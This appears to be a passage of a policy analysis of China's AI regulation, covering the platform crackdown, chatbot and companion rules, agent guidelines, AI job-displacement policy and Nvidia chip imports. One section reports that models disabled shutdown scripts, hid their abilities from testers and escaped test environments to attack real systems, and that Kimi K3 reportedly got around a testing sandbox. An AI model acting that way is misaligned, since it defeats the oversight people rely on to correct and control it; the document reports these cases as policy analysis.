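| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the United States, and ahead in facial recognition | A crackdown on internet platforms; the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
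| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; high youth unemployment; property investment down 10% | Behind again, after ChatGPT and the American chip controls | Softer rules on generative AI; delay of a general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Labelling rules and closer control of DeepSeek, alongside a drive to use AI everywhere |

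The science ministry led AI policy at first, and the Cyberspace Administration took over during the crackdown. In the slump that followed, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, gained influence. It was the second of seven signatories to the 2023 rules on generative AI, and signing order is a rough guide to power in the Chinese bureaucracy. It also began to assess how new rules would affect the economy and business confidence.

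Singer and Sheehan's own figures don't fully support their claim that economic strength and technological confidence rose and fell together until 2025. From 2017 to 2020 the economy grew steadily while the leadership thought China was behind in AI, and regulation stayed light. This may mean that confidence in the technology matters more than growth, or that officials had not yet seen much AI worth regulating. The start of the crackdown is also hard to attribute to economic strength, since they date it to early 2020, when the pandemic was shrinking the economy. The harshest measures, however, came after growth had recovered.

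Singer and Sheehan's account would be wrong if Beijing imposed costly new controls while both the economy and the AI industry were weak, or kept loosening its rules while both were strong. When one is strong and the other weak, as in 2025, the account makes no clear prediction, and they admit that Beijing has become harder to anticipate. Beijing's confidence is also hard to observe, and an analyst who infers it from a crackdown can't then use it to explain that crackdown. The four periods contain only three changes of direction, a small sample for testing any theory.

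A simpler explanation is that regulators write rules for each new kind of product once many people use it. *China's new AI rules*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the 2026 rules in roughly this way, as filling gaps opened by agents and AI companions. This explains what the rules cover and much of their timing, but the cycle is more useful for explaining how harsh they are.

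### What the platform crackdown cost

In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant had expected to raise about $34 billion. The following April regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and in July they opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. The government also dismantled most for-profit school tutoring, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars that employed many graduates.

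Investors lost far more than the companies paid in fines. Alibaba was worth about $850 billion in late October 2020 and less than $200 billion two years later. Common estimates put the loss across Chinese technology companies at over $1 trillion. Lockdowns, rising American interest rates and the threat of removal from American stock exchanges account for part of these losses. But if the crackdown caused only a third of Alibaba's fall, it still cost shareholders over $210 billion, more than 75 times the company's fine, mostly because investors were reacting to what regulators might do next.

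The crackdown shows that the Party will accept large losses to keep private companies under control. It is weaker evidence about AI policy, because regulators were targeting monopolies, risky lending, data and the political influence of billionaires. Singer and Sheehan think many in the Party believed that strict regulation would not slow AI much, since Chinese companies already dominated facial recognition. But the crackdown hit the companies that were funding much of China's AI research, in the two years before ChatGPT. Nobody can say how much of China's later lag came from this. The leadership misjudged the damage rather than knowingly trading AI progress for order, and it changed course when growth collapsed in 2022.

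### Rules for feeds, deepfakes and chatbots

The first rules specifically for AI took effect in March 2022 and covered recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what appears in a news or video feed. By then hundreds of millions of people used such feeds, and personalisation could keep them from seeing the Party's chosen top stories. Companies had to register their algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations and promote "positive energy". Some platforms added the switch, but according to Singer and Sheehan many of the other duties were too vague to enforce. The registry had a more lasting effect because officials later adapted it for chatbots.

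Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar content, followed in January 2023. They required labels on synthetic content and the real names of users. By then ChatGPT had appeared and the economy had slumped, so the conditions that had favoured the crackdown's strict rules were gone. Yet the Cyberspace Administration's draft measures on generative AI, published in April 2023, were even stricter.

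The draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, a standard that no large language model could meet. It also covered research and development, required a security assessment before any public launch, and gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. Chinese academics published detailed objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published that July, instead required companies to take effective measures to improve their data quality. Regulators exempted research and services not offered to the public, limited the security assessment to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and dropped the three-month deadline. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase often heard in Party circles, was the title of an article by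 Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who took part in the debate.

Even the softer rules caused delays. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, when regulators cleared the first group of chatbots. A shortage of computing capacity may explain part of the delay. Still, this is the clearest case in which concern for order slowed China's progress in AI. American companies were gathering data and revenue from the public while their leading Chinese competitor waited more than five months.

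To win approval, a provider has to pass tests that a standards committee set out in early 2024. It needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Its model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history that the model ought to answer. Regulators included this list to support economic growth, since a chatbot that refuses everything is of no use to the economy.

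The pace of approvals rose by about 40% between 2023 and 2024. Singer and Sheehan report that companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but the measures took effect only on 15 August 2023, so the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20.

### The law that keeps not arriving

China still has no general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of the national legislature promised only "further research" on AI legislation. In May, the State Council promised in its annual plan to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, but none of the 14 draft laws it intended to submit was about AI. *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (National Law Review, 2026) lists them, including amendments to the laws on water,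 teachers and road traffic. *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Caixin, 2026) reports that the economic planners again promised to speed up the work on 3 November.

Beijing benefits from the delay in passing a law because ministries can write, soften or drop narrow measures within months, which suits a leadership that wants to adjust control as the economy changes. A law would bind the ministries as well as the companies. But without one, regulation of frontier safety has no firm legal basis. If Beijing promised Washington that it would test its most capable models, it would first have to find existing legal powers, or write new ones, to make its laboratories comply.

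### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible notice and hidden data in the file. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement increased in 2026, mainly over these labels. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI, but this comes from a small news site and needs confirmation. Labels cost companies little to add, protect people from fraud, and help the state trace fake videos to their source.

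The rules on human-like AI services, which came into force on 15 July 2026, are more demanding. They cover companions, virtual partners and other products that offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the requirements. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and must identify younger users and move them to a restricted mode. When a user seems addicted, the app must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user talks of suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

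Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, which is trivial for a large company. Large companies have more to fear from an order to close the service. In July, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that two of China's biggest technology companies were withdrawing features before the deadline. The rules did make companies give up products, though in a part of the market that contributes little to factories or offices.

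As in 2023, regulators narrowed their first draft. The December 2025 draft covered products that imitate human personality "and/or" engage in emotional interaction, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). It could have applied to a chatty customer-service assistant. The draft caused heated discussion among Chinese AI specialists, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final version excludes customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research.

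Beijing has treated AI agents more gently. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidelines, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. Under the guidelines, developers should distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those the agent may make alone, and the user should keep the final say. In sensitive industries, officials will decide where companies may use agents and can require filings, tests and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies will mostly assess themselves. The guidelines also support the AI Plus target for agents, and City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* counts 19 uses that the government wants to encourage.

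News reports made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article carried by The Standard, says developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. In the translated text, this is an aim for research and tool-building, with no deadline or penalty. A mandatory national standard on agent safety, now in preparation, could turn such aims into duties. On 4 November, a state research institute and companies including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba published a voluntary pact that promises risk assessments, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for agents that misbehave, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险*.

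### Whether 2026 fits the cycle

The economy grew by 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026, driven by technology exports, according to China Briefing. Growth was modest while Chinese AI companies were doing well, the same mixture that Singer and Sheehan found in 2025. Beijing has since added rules and enforced them more actively, as their account would predict when confidence in Chinese technology is high, but nothing in 2026 resembles the crackdown of 2021. Beijing has narrowed a draft after complaints and kept fines low. The economic planners signed both the rules on human-like services and the agent guidelines directly after the Cyberspace Administration, so by signing order, the measure Carnegie uses, they have kept the position they gained during the slump.

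The cycle makes no firm prediction for mixed conditions, so this mixed result neither confirms nor refutes it. The targets of the controls are more informative. Regulators have been strict with AI companions for teenagers, which have little economic value, and lenient with office agents, on which AI Plus depends. They seem to have learned to tighten where control does little economic harm. If so, growth and stability conflict less than they did in 2021, and outsiders can learn little from the record about how much growth Beijing would give up for safety, because the leadership has rarely had to choose. A binding limit on industrial agents or on the release of open-weight models would be a real test of that.

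Beijing's treatment of DeepSeek is harder to classify. After the company's success, provincial officials reportedly began to screen its investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan count this as renewed control. These measures make it harder for the company to raise money and for its researchers to learn abroad. But a government in a race would guard its best laboratory in much the same way, so this kind of tightening fits the pure race account at least as well as the rival account.

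### Content, users and accidents

In Chinese AI rules, *anquan* (safety or security) covers three different aims. One is to control content, so that AI doesn't spread political dissent, pornography or rumours. Another is to protect users from fraud, addiction and misuse of their data. The third, which matters most for an agreement with Washington, is to prevent catastrophic accidents, above all the loss of human control over a powerful system. A company can do well on one aim and badly on another, for example if its chatbot never mentions Tiananmen but helps someone break into a power grid.

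| Rule or document | Content control | User protection | Catastrophic accidents and loss of control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2022 | Central | Users can switch off personalised feeds | No | Binding |
| Deep synthesis, 2023 | Central | Some protection against fraud | No | Binding |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Central | Personal data and complaints | No | Binding |
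| Content labels, 2025 | Central | Helps people to recognise fakes | No | Binding |
| Human-like services, 2026 | Long list of banned content | Central | No | Binding |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Requires "mainstream" values | User keeps the final say | Briefly, as loss of operational control | Guidance |
| Safety framework 3.0, 2026 | Yes | Yes | At length | Guidance |

Companies do not have to follow the documents that deal with catastrophic accidents. Nearly every measure includes content controls, even those meant to protect users. For example, the list of what an AI companion may not say starts with threats to national security and ends with insults and rumours.

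The Party may be less anxious about AI and content than it was. CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* covers a November 2025 session at which Xi called for firmer control of the internet. Its translators conclude that he sees AI more as a help to that control than as a threat to it. Singer and Sheehan suggest that this is because only one user sees a chatbot's forbidden answer, whereas a social media post can reach millions. Such confidence allows regulators to relax and gives them time to address other dangers if they want to.

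On paper, Chinese authorities have been paying more attention to the risk of AI escaping human control. A framework published under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance in September 2024 said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, goes further. It says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and raises the question of whether this could outrun human foresight and control. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems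 to get a better score.

In the same document, the committee makes innovation the "first priority" and promises only to study common guidelines on catastrophic risk. It also lists foreign export controls, which could cut off China's supply of chips and software, among the safety risks of AI. American officials might well agree with the passages on loss of control but find that talks about safety had turned into talks about export controls on Nvidia's chips.

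### What Chinese laboratories test for

Around the time of R1's release, 16 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments much like those that international companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the launch as a sign that China is talking more concretely about catastrophic risks. The association has strong official support but can't order a company to hand over a model.

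The law requires little beyond these promises. Zhang Linghan told an interviewer that China's frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. She said they rely on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", as quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Yet China makes companies test a chatbot's politics with 2,000 questions.

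State institutes have started to fill the gap. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks, according to issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. At about the same time, the standards committee set up a working group on AI safety, after the spread of an agent called OpenClaw alarmed several agencies. A state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to issue 24 of the newsletter. The think tank also ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

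Concordia runs its own tests. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek and OpenAI. According to a later issue of its newsletter, Concordia launched a second version in July 2026 and said several models had crossed a key threshold. However, an outside group can test only the models companies release and has no say over those they use in-house.

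The danger now extends to Chinese models. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about models that escape such environments and attack real systems. Geopolitechs had reported in May that many Chinese experts thought American fears were overstated, because people could always limit an agent's computing power, money and permissions, or shut it down. In the incidents that the standards committee listed in September, models got around some of those limits.

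### Does the habit of control carry over?

An optimist can point out that Beijing already has a registry, tests before launch, provincial offices that read the results, and the power to take a service offline. Officials built the registry for news feeds and adapted it for chatbots within about 18 months. To test whether a model helps with bioweapons or tries to escape, they would need better examiners and new questions, but not a new kind of authority. The Party also has an unusually direct motive to do this, because it tolerates no organised power outside its control, and an AI system that gathers resources and resists shutdown would be such a power.

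Critics of this argument reply that censorship has trained officials in the wrong skills. Officials test the content that a finished product shows the public, but loss of control could begin in a laboratory with an unreleased model, and the 2023 measures exempt such research. Critics also object that the standard of success is too lenient. A regulator can tolerate a chatbot that gives an unacceptable answer to one question in ten, but if companies run ten million agent tasks a day, even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce 100 dangerous acts daily.

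Open-weight models weaken the old methods further. The Cyberspace Administration can shut down a website, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The standards committee acknowledges that users can remove such a model's safeguards and that its developer cannot fix every copy. Yet AI Plus relies on these models, so Beijing has an economic reason to leave this gap in its control.

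Concern about loss of control does not make Beijing welcome American proposals either. On the day the committee published its framework, a China Daily editorial dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a "coordinated play", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

The critics have the stronger argument about motive. China's record of censorship shows that it will burden companies to protect the Party, but is weak evidence of what it would give up to prevent an accident that has not happened. The optimists are right that China has the capacity to enforce rules, which matters for an agreement. If Xi promised tests for the most capable models, his officials could probably impose them on the few companies that build such models. Rules shared with the United States might even have some appeal in China, because Chinese companies would not then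 bear the cost of testing alone. But the offices that would run these tests also run the political tests, and Beijing would not want foreigners looking through their files. An economic slump could also lead Beijing to abandon the promise, as the slump of 2022 led it to abandon much of the crackdown.

The mandatory standard for agents will show whether officials are ready to go further. If it covers only what agents say and whether they respect a user's permissions, it will continue the approach of the past decade. Requiring companies to test agents for escape and deception before using them in their own laboratories would be new, and it would slow the developers Beijing most wants to succeed.

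## Whether fear of job losses slows AI in China

Growth and stability conflict most directly over jobs. A company that replaces half its clerks with software adds to growth, but city officials then have to worry about unrest among the clerks who lost their jobs. If Beijing is willing to slow AI to preserve stability, its employment policy should show it.

### Unemployment, and what the figures miss

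China's urban unemployment rate was 5.1% in October 2026, within the government's target of about 5.5% for the year, according to 24 Chasa's *Безработицата в китайските градове спадна до 5,1% през октомври* (2026). Unemployment was much higher among the young, at 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, compared with 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to United Daily News's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026).

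The youth unemployment rate is a share of only those young people who work or want to work. It now excludes students, so it can't be compared with the 2023 figure of 21.3%. Anadolu Agency's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026) reported that the record under the current method is 18.9%, reached in August 2025 and again in August 2026. The rate rises every summer when graduates start looking for work (about 12.7 million in 2026), so much of the fall since August is probably seasonal.

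These statistics would be slow to show damage from AI. Anyone who did an hour's paid work in the survey week counts as employed, including a laid-off designer who now delivers meals. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc xây dựng cơ chế đánh giá tác động của AI* cites a Chinese institute's forecast that 320 million people, nearly half the workforce, would be in flexible work in 2026. The other headline figure, new urban jobs, subtracts retirements but not layoffs. China could have reached the 10.52 million reported for the first nine months of 2026 while losing millions of other jobs. None of these figures separate the effects of AI from those of the property slump and weak consumer demand, which probably explain most of the trouble so far.

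### What people in China think about AI and work

In international polls, Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of them thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. But Ipsos's Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and people who like AI products may not want their employers to adopt them.

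Evidence about jobs in particular is thin. A Chinese journal article on employment "resilience" concluded that AI both breaks up traditional jobs and makes new kinds of work possible, but its 405 questionnaires and 40 interviews are too small a sample to show national opinion.

Indirect evidence points to real anxiety about job losses. In *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, Pak (2026) described workers as vulnerable because top leaders are pushing AI in a sluggish economy. Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one of the country's best-known experts on labour, wrote *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* in response to growing public concern. According to HK01, a Hong Kong news site, the state newspaper Workers' Daily has called the fear of replacement a misreading, which suggests that the fear is common enough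 for state media to address.

The Party has reason to take youth unemployment seriously whether or not AI is to blame, partly because jobless graduates are the people who expected most from the system. Asia Society Policy Institute's *China 2026* (2025) links youth unemployment to disillusionment and a wish to emigrate, and raises the question of whether the Party can keep its legitimacy while managing such discontent.

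### How the October guidelines came about

China's policy on AI and jobs began with a brief request in the State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025 that officials assess the risks of AI to employment. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a separate document, and in March the government's annual work report called for more effective measures to promote employment as AI develops, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026).

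In June the cabinet published a five-year plan for its "employment-first" strategy. The plan makes avoiding large-scale unemployment the "bottom line" and calls for "employment-friendly" development. The cabinet also wants a survey system to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys, and VnEconomy reports that officials will look for early signs in electricity use, social insurance records and mobile payments. Unlike its predecessor, the plan sets no numerical target for new urban jobs over the five years. That may be prudent, since nobody knows how AI will affect the labour market by 2030, but it also leaves officials with one fewer target to be judged against.

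In July four agencies, including the labour ministry and the state planners, promised to speed up work on the assessment system, according to National Business Daily. The State Council's General Office signed guidelines on 16 October and published them on 23 October. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) lists their 18 tasks in six areas.

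| Area | Tasks | Likely effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation | Jobs in new fields; help for small firms; start-ups; new occupations | Faster |
| Employment-friendly adoption | Jobs in traditional industries; less displacement; risk assessments | Slower in some labour-intensive work |
| Skills | AI specialists; training programmes | Faster |
| Employment services | AI in carrying out policy; smarter job services; help for people who change jobs | Slightly faster |
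| Rights and social security | Rights of people who work alongside AI; insurance for flexible workers; income distribution | Small, through employers' costs |
| Monitoring and response | Early warning; research; plans for dealing with job losses | None yet, but it could lead to limits later |

Only two of the 18 tasks, those on displacement and risk assessment, directly concern how fast companies adopt AI. Most of the others would help AI spread.

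### What binds, and who enforces it

The document is an "opinion", a type of instruction that lower officials must carry out but that creates no fines for companies. Its wording is weakest where delay would cost employers money. The cabinet encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected staff in advance and help them retrain or change posts. United Daily News's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業* opens with the claim that Beijing requires companies to explore this, but later uses the weaker verb "encourage".

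The risk assessments are firmer. Rai (2026) explains in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* that they apply to AI projects in fields with market-access requirements (usually those where a company needs official permission to operate) if the projects could significantly affect jobs. Rai mentions no threshold for "significantly" and no power to stop a project that does badly in its assessment. Officials would instead coordinate support for the workers.

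Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) says officials must take care over the "scope, pace, and intensity" of AI in labour-intensive industries. Nobody has set numerical limits, so local governments decide what this means. The guidelines also cover wages, rest and unemployment insurance, where workers already have enforceable legal rights.

Local governments have to carry all this out, with labour departments and development-and-reform departments coordinating. The development-and-reform departments also promote AI Plus. According to Yicai, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning commission, promised at a press conference on 3 November to watch for job displacement and to extend AI Plus, starting with dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining. Introducing AI first in jobs that few people want is a sensible way to reconcile the two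 aims, for as long as there are enough such jobs to automate.

Local targets encourage officials to adopt AI quickly. In December 2025 Chongqing's city government set a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2026, a year earlier than the national target, and more than 80% by 2027. The city's plan of July 2026 adds a target of a core industry worth over 250 billion yuan by 2030. Outsiders can't easily tell how much such targets count towards a promotion. Research on the Party's personnel system generally finds that growth and met targets help an official's career, while serious unrest can end it. A mayor with those incentives would push AI hard and step in when a particular layoff looked likely to cause protests. This would delay some projects but slow AI very little overall.

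### What courts have decided

Courts and arbitrators have done more than the cabinet to make it expensive for companies to replace workers with AI. Xinhua's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* describes the case of a worker surnamed Zhou, which the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published in April 2026. A technology company paid Zhou 25,000 yuan a month to check the output of language models. When models took over the task, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan. He refused, and the company dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan. Zhou won at arbitration and then in two courts.

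The case depended on a clause in the Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform. The judges held that this covers events such as a relocation or merger, but not the company's use of AI. They also thought the company's offer of other work at a 40% pay cut was unreasonable. In December 2025 Beijing's labour bureau had publicised a similar arbitration won by a map data collector. The panel in that case reasoned that the employer had chosen to adopt AI and was passing the risk on to its staff.

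These decisions don't forbid automation. Chinese courts are not bound by each other's rulings the way American courts are, although officials publicise model cases so that other judges will follow them. Thubron notes in *A Chinese court just ruled companies can't fire workers* that employers may still restructure if they negotiate, retrain people and offer them reasonable posts. Compensation is also a limited deterrent. The offer Zhou rejected was worth about twelve and a half months of his pay. Even if the company had ended up paying twice that, it would have saved as much on his pay in about two years, not counting the cost of the AI.

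### A call centre under the guidelines

Suppose a company runs a call centre for several banks, employs 1,000 people and wants AI to take over 600 of their jobs. Such a company needs a telecoms licence in China, so the project probably falls under the risk assessment. Officials would estimate how many people would lose their jobs and whether the city has other work for them. They could then press the company to automate in stages. A garment factory needs no comparable permit and would probably escape the assessment, although garment workers are among those the cabinet is worried about.

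Next, the guidelines encourage the company to tell its staff early and to offer retraining or transfers. If it still wants to dismiss people, it must follow the Labour Contract Law. An employer that lays off 20 or more people, or a tenth of its workforce, must explain the plan to the union or the staff 30 days ahead and report it to the labour department. The law allows mass layoffs for "major technological innovation" if the employer has first tried to change people's contracts. The Hangzhou company relied on a different clause, so an employer may find it easier to justify dismissing 600 people than dismissing one. Dismissed workers are due severance pay, unemployment insurance if they qualify, and help from the local employment service.

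Rules that only "encourage" the company to keep its workers would have to overcome a large financial incentive to replace them. If each worker earns 8,000 yuan a month and AI does the same job for 2,000, replacing 600 people saves 3.6 million yuan a month, or 43.2 million a year. The law sets severance at about a month's pay for each year of service, and double that for an unlawful dismissal. The table assumes an average of three years' service.

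| What the company does | Cost in severance and lost savings |
|---|---|
| Dismisses all 600 at once, lawfully | 14.4 million yuan |
| Dismisses all 600 at once and loses in court | 28.8 million yuan |
| Keeps everyone for a six-month buffer, then dismisses them lawfully | 36 million yuan |
| Waits for 25 people a month to leave of their own accord, which takes two years | 43.2 million yuan |

With these hypothetical but plausible numbers, even losing in court is cheaper than a six-month buffer, unless the workers demand their jobs back, which the law allows. A private company would therefore delay only if officials pressured it or it feared a public dispute. State-owned companies would be easier to persuade because the Party appoints their managers.

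### Slower at home, without a treaty

If the officials do pressure the company and it takes two years, the delay would not stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from training their next models. The model that answers the banks' customers already exists. At most, Chinese developers would earn somewhat less from business customers and have less to spend on research. None of the 18 tasks limits the training of frontier models.

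Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says the guidelines bring employment goals into the whole process of AI development, from research to use, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site citing China Daily. That may be her hope, but the guidelines' tasks are about using AI, training workers and looking after those who lose out. A professor at Renmin University wrote in China Education Daily in November that slowing the displacement of workers does not mean pausing AI's development. He also warned that unchecked job losses would create resistance to AI, so in his view the guidelines protect the technology's future in China.

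Beijing also doesn't need American help to slow the adoption of AI at home. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so advances in American models reach Chinese offices mainly after Chinese companies have matched them, and Beijing can decide where those companies may sell their models. Exporters are a partial exception, because a factory that automates slowly may lose orders to a foreign rival. But for clothes or toys, that rival is more likely to be in Vietnam or Bangladesh than in the United States, so a deal with Washington wouldn't help.

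The guidelines are weak evidence against the pure race account. A government racing to AGI could have issued the same document, since it places no requirements on the leading laboratories and might keep the public quiet while they work.

Fear of unemployment could still matter to an agreement if AI improved very suddenly. Retraining and staged layoffs take years, so they would be too slow if a model became able to do most office work within months. Beijing might then welcome slower progress in frontier AI, provided the Americans slowed down too. But it could also restrict the model's use at home without making concessions or accepting inspectors. The same fear gives Beijing a reason to refuse any international rule on deployment, because it would want to keep the power to speed up adoption in one industry and slow it in another as its labour market changed.

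### More AI as the cure for unemployment

Some people expect a government afraid of unemployment to want AI to spread faster, because growth creates jobs. The guidelines partly support this view. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) puts job creation first among the aims. Workers' Daily, as relayed by HK01, cited a World Economic Forum forecast that 170 million jobs will be created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million lost. But the forecast covers every major change in the labour market, including ageing and the move to clean energy, so it can't show that AI adds jobs on balance. Xinhua also reports that advertisements for AI jobs on one recruitment site rose by 789% in a year, but it doesn't give the starting number.

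The dispute is mainly over whether demand will grow faster than productivity. China has roughly 470 million urban workers. If AI lets each of them produce 1% more and sales rise by 1.5%, employers need about 2.4 million more people. If sales rise by only 0.5%, they need about 2.4 million fewer, and unemployment goes from 5.1% to about 5.6%, just over the government's target. In Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit worries that total demand may fall if every company uses AI to cut costs. He doesn't rule out official guidance on layoffs later.

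Timing is a further problem for the optimists. Cai (2025) argues that new jobs may be fewer than the old ones and arrive later, and Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore makes the same point about the lag. Ageing should help in the long run, since a shrinking workforce leaves more posts to fill, but a retired bricklayer's job is of little use to a graduate who wanted to work in a bank. Cai wants better welfare and changes to household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's place of origin and leaves migrant workers with less support if they lose their jobs. These reforms would do more for displaced workers than a buffer period, but would cost the state far more.

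Because demand is weak, the pessimists about jobs are probably right about the next few years, though the optimists may be right about the 2030s. Beijing is hedging by promoting AI where it expects new jobs and asking for patience where many people could lose theirs. If the optimists prevail in Beijing, the hope of new jobs will give the government another reason to resist limits on deployment, but little reason to resist a cap on the largest training runs.

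## What Beijing does when security costs it income

Slowing automation in a call centre costs Beijing little income. Limiting purchases of advanced American AI chips costs more, because Chinese companies badly want the chips and could make money with them. But every purchase makes China more dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. A government that put AI progress above all else would still take every chip it could get.

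### What Washington allowed and what Beijing let in

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, has made weaker versions for China since Washington restricted exports in 2022. In April 2025 Washington restricted one of these, the H20, as well (Fortune, 2025). The Trump administration allowed sales again that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue. But on 31 July China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip, and from about August Chinese officials blocked sales in practice, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion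 a year.

In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, a chip with roughly six times the H20's performance. It is still a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the American terms. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff, and Washington approved only ten Chinese buyers.

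Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered letting them buy the chips only if they also bought Chinese ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. iTnews' *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips* reported that in January 2026 officials asked some companies to halt orders while the government decided what to do. Soon afterwards they told companies not to buy the chips "unless necessary" and told customs officers not to let the chips in. By then Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock. At about $27,000 each, the orders were worth about $54 billion.

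Beijing relented a little in July, allowing companies to apply for permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). A few days later Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

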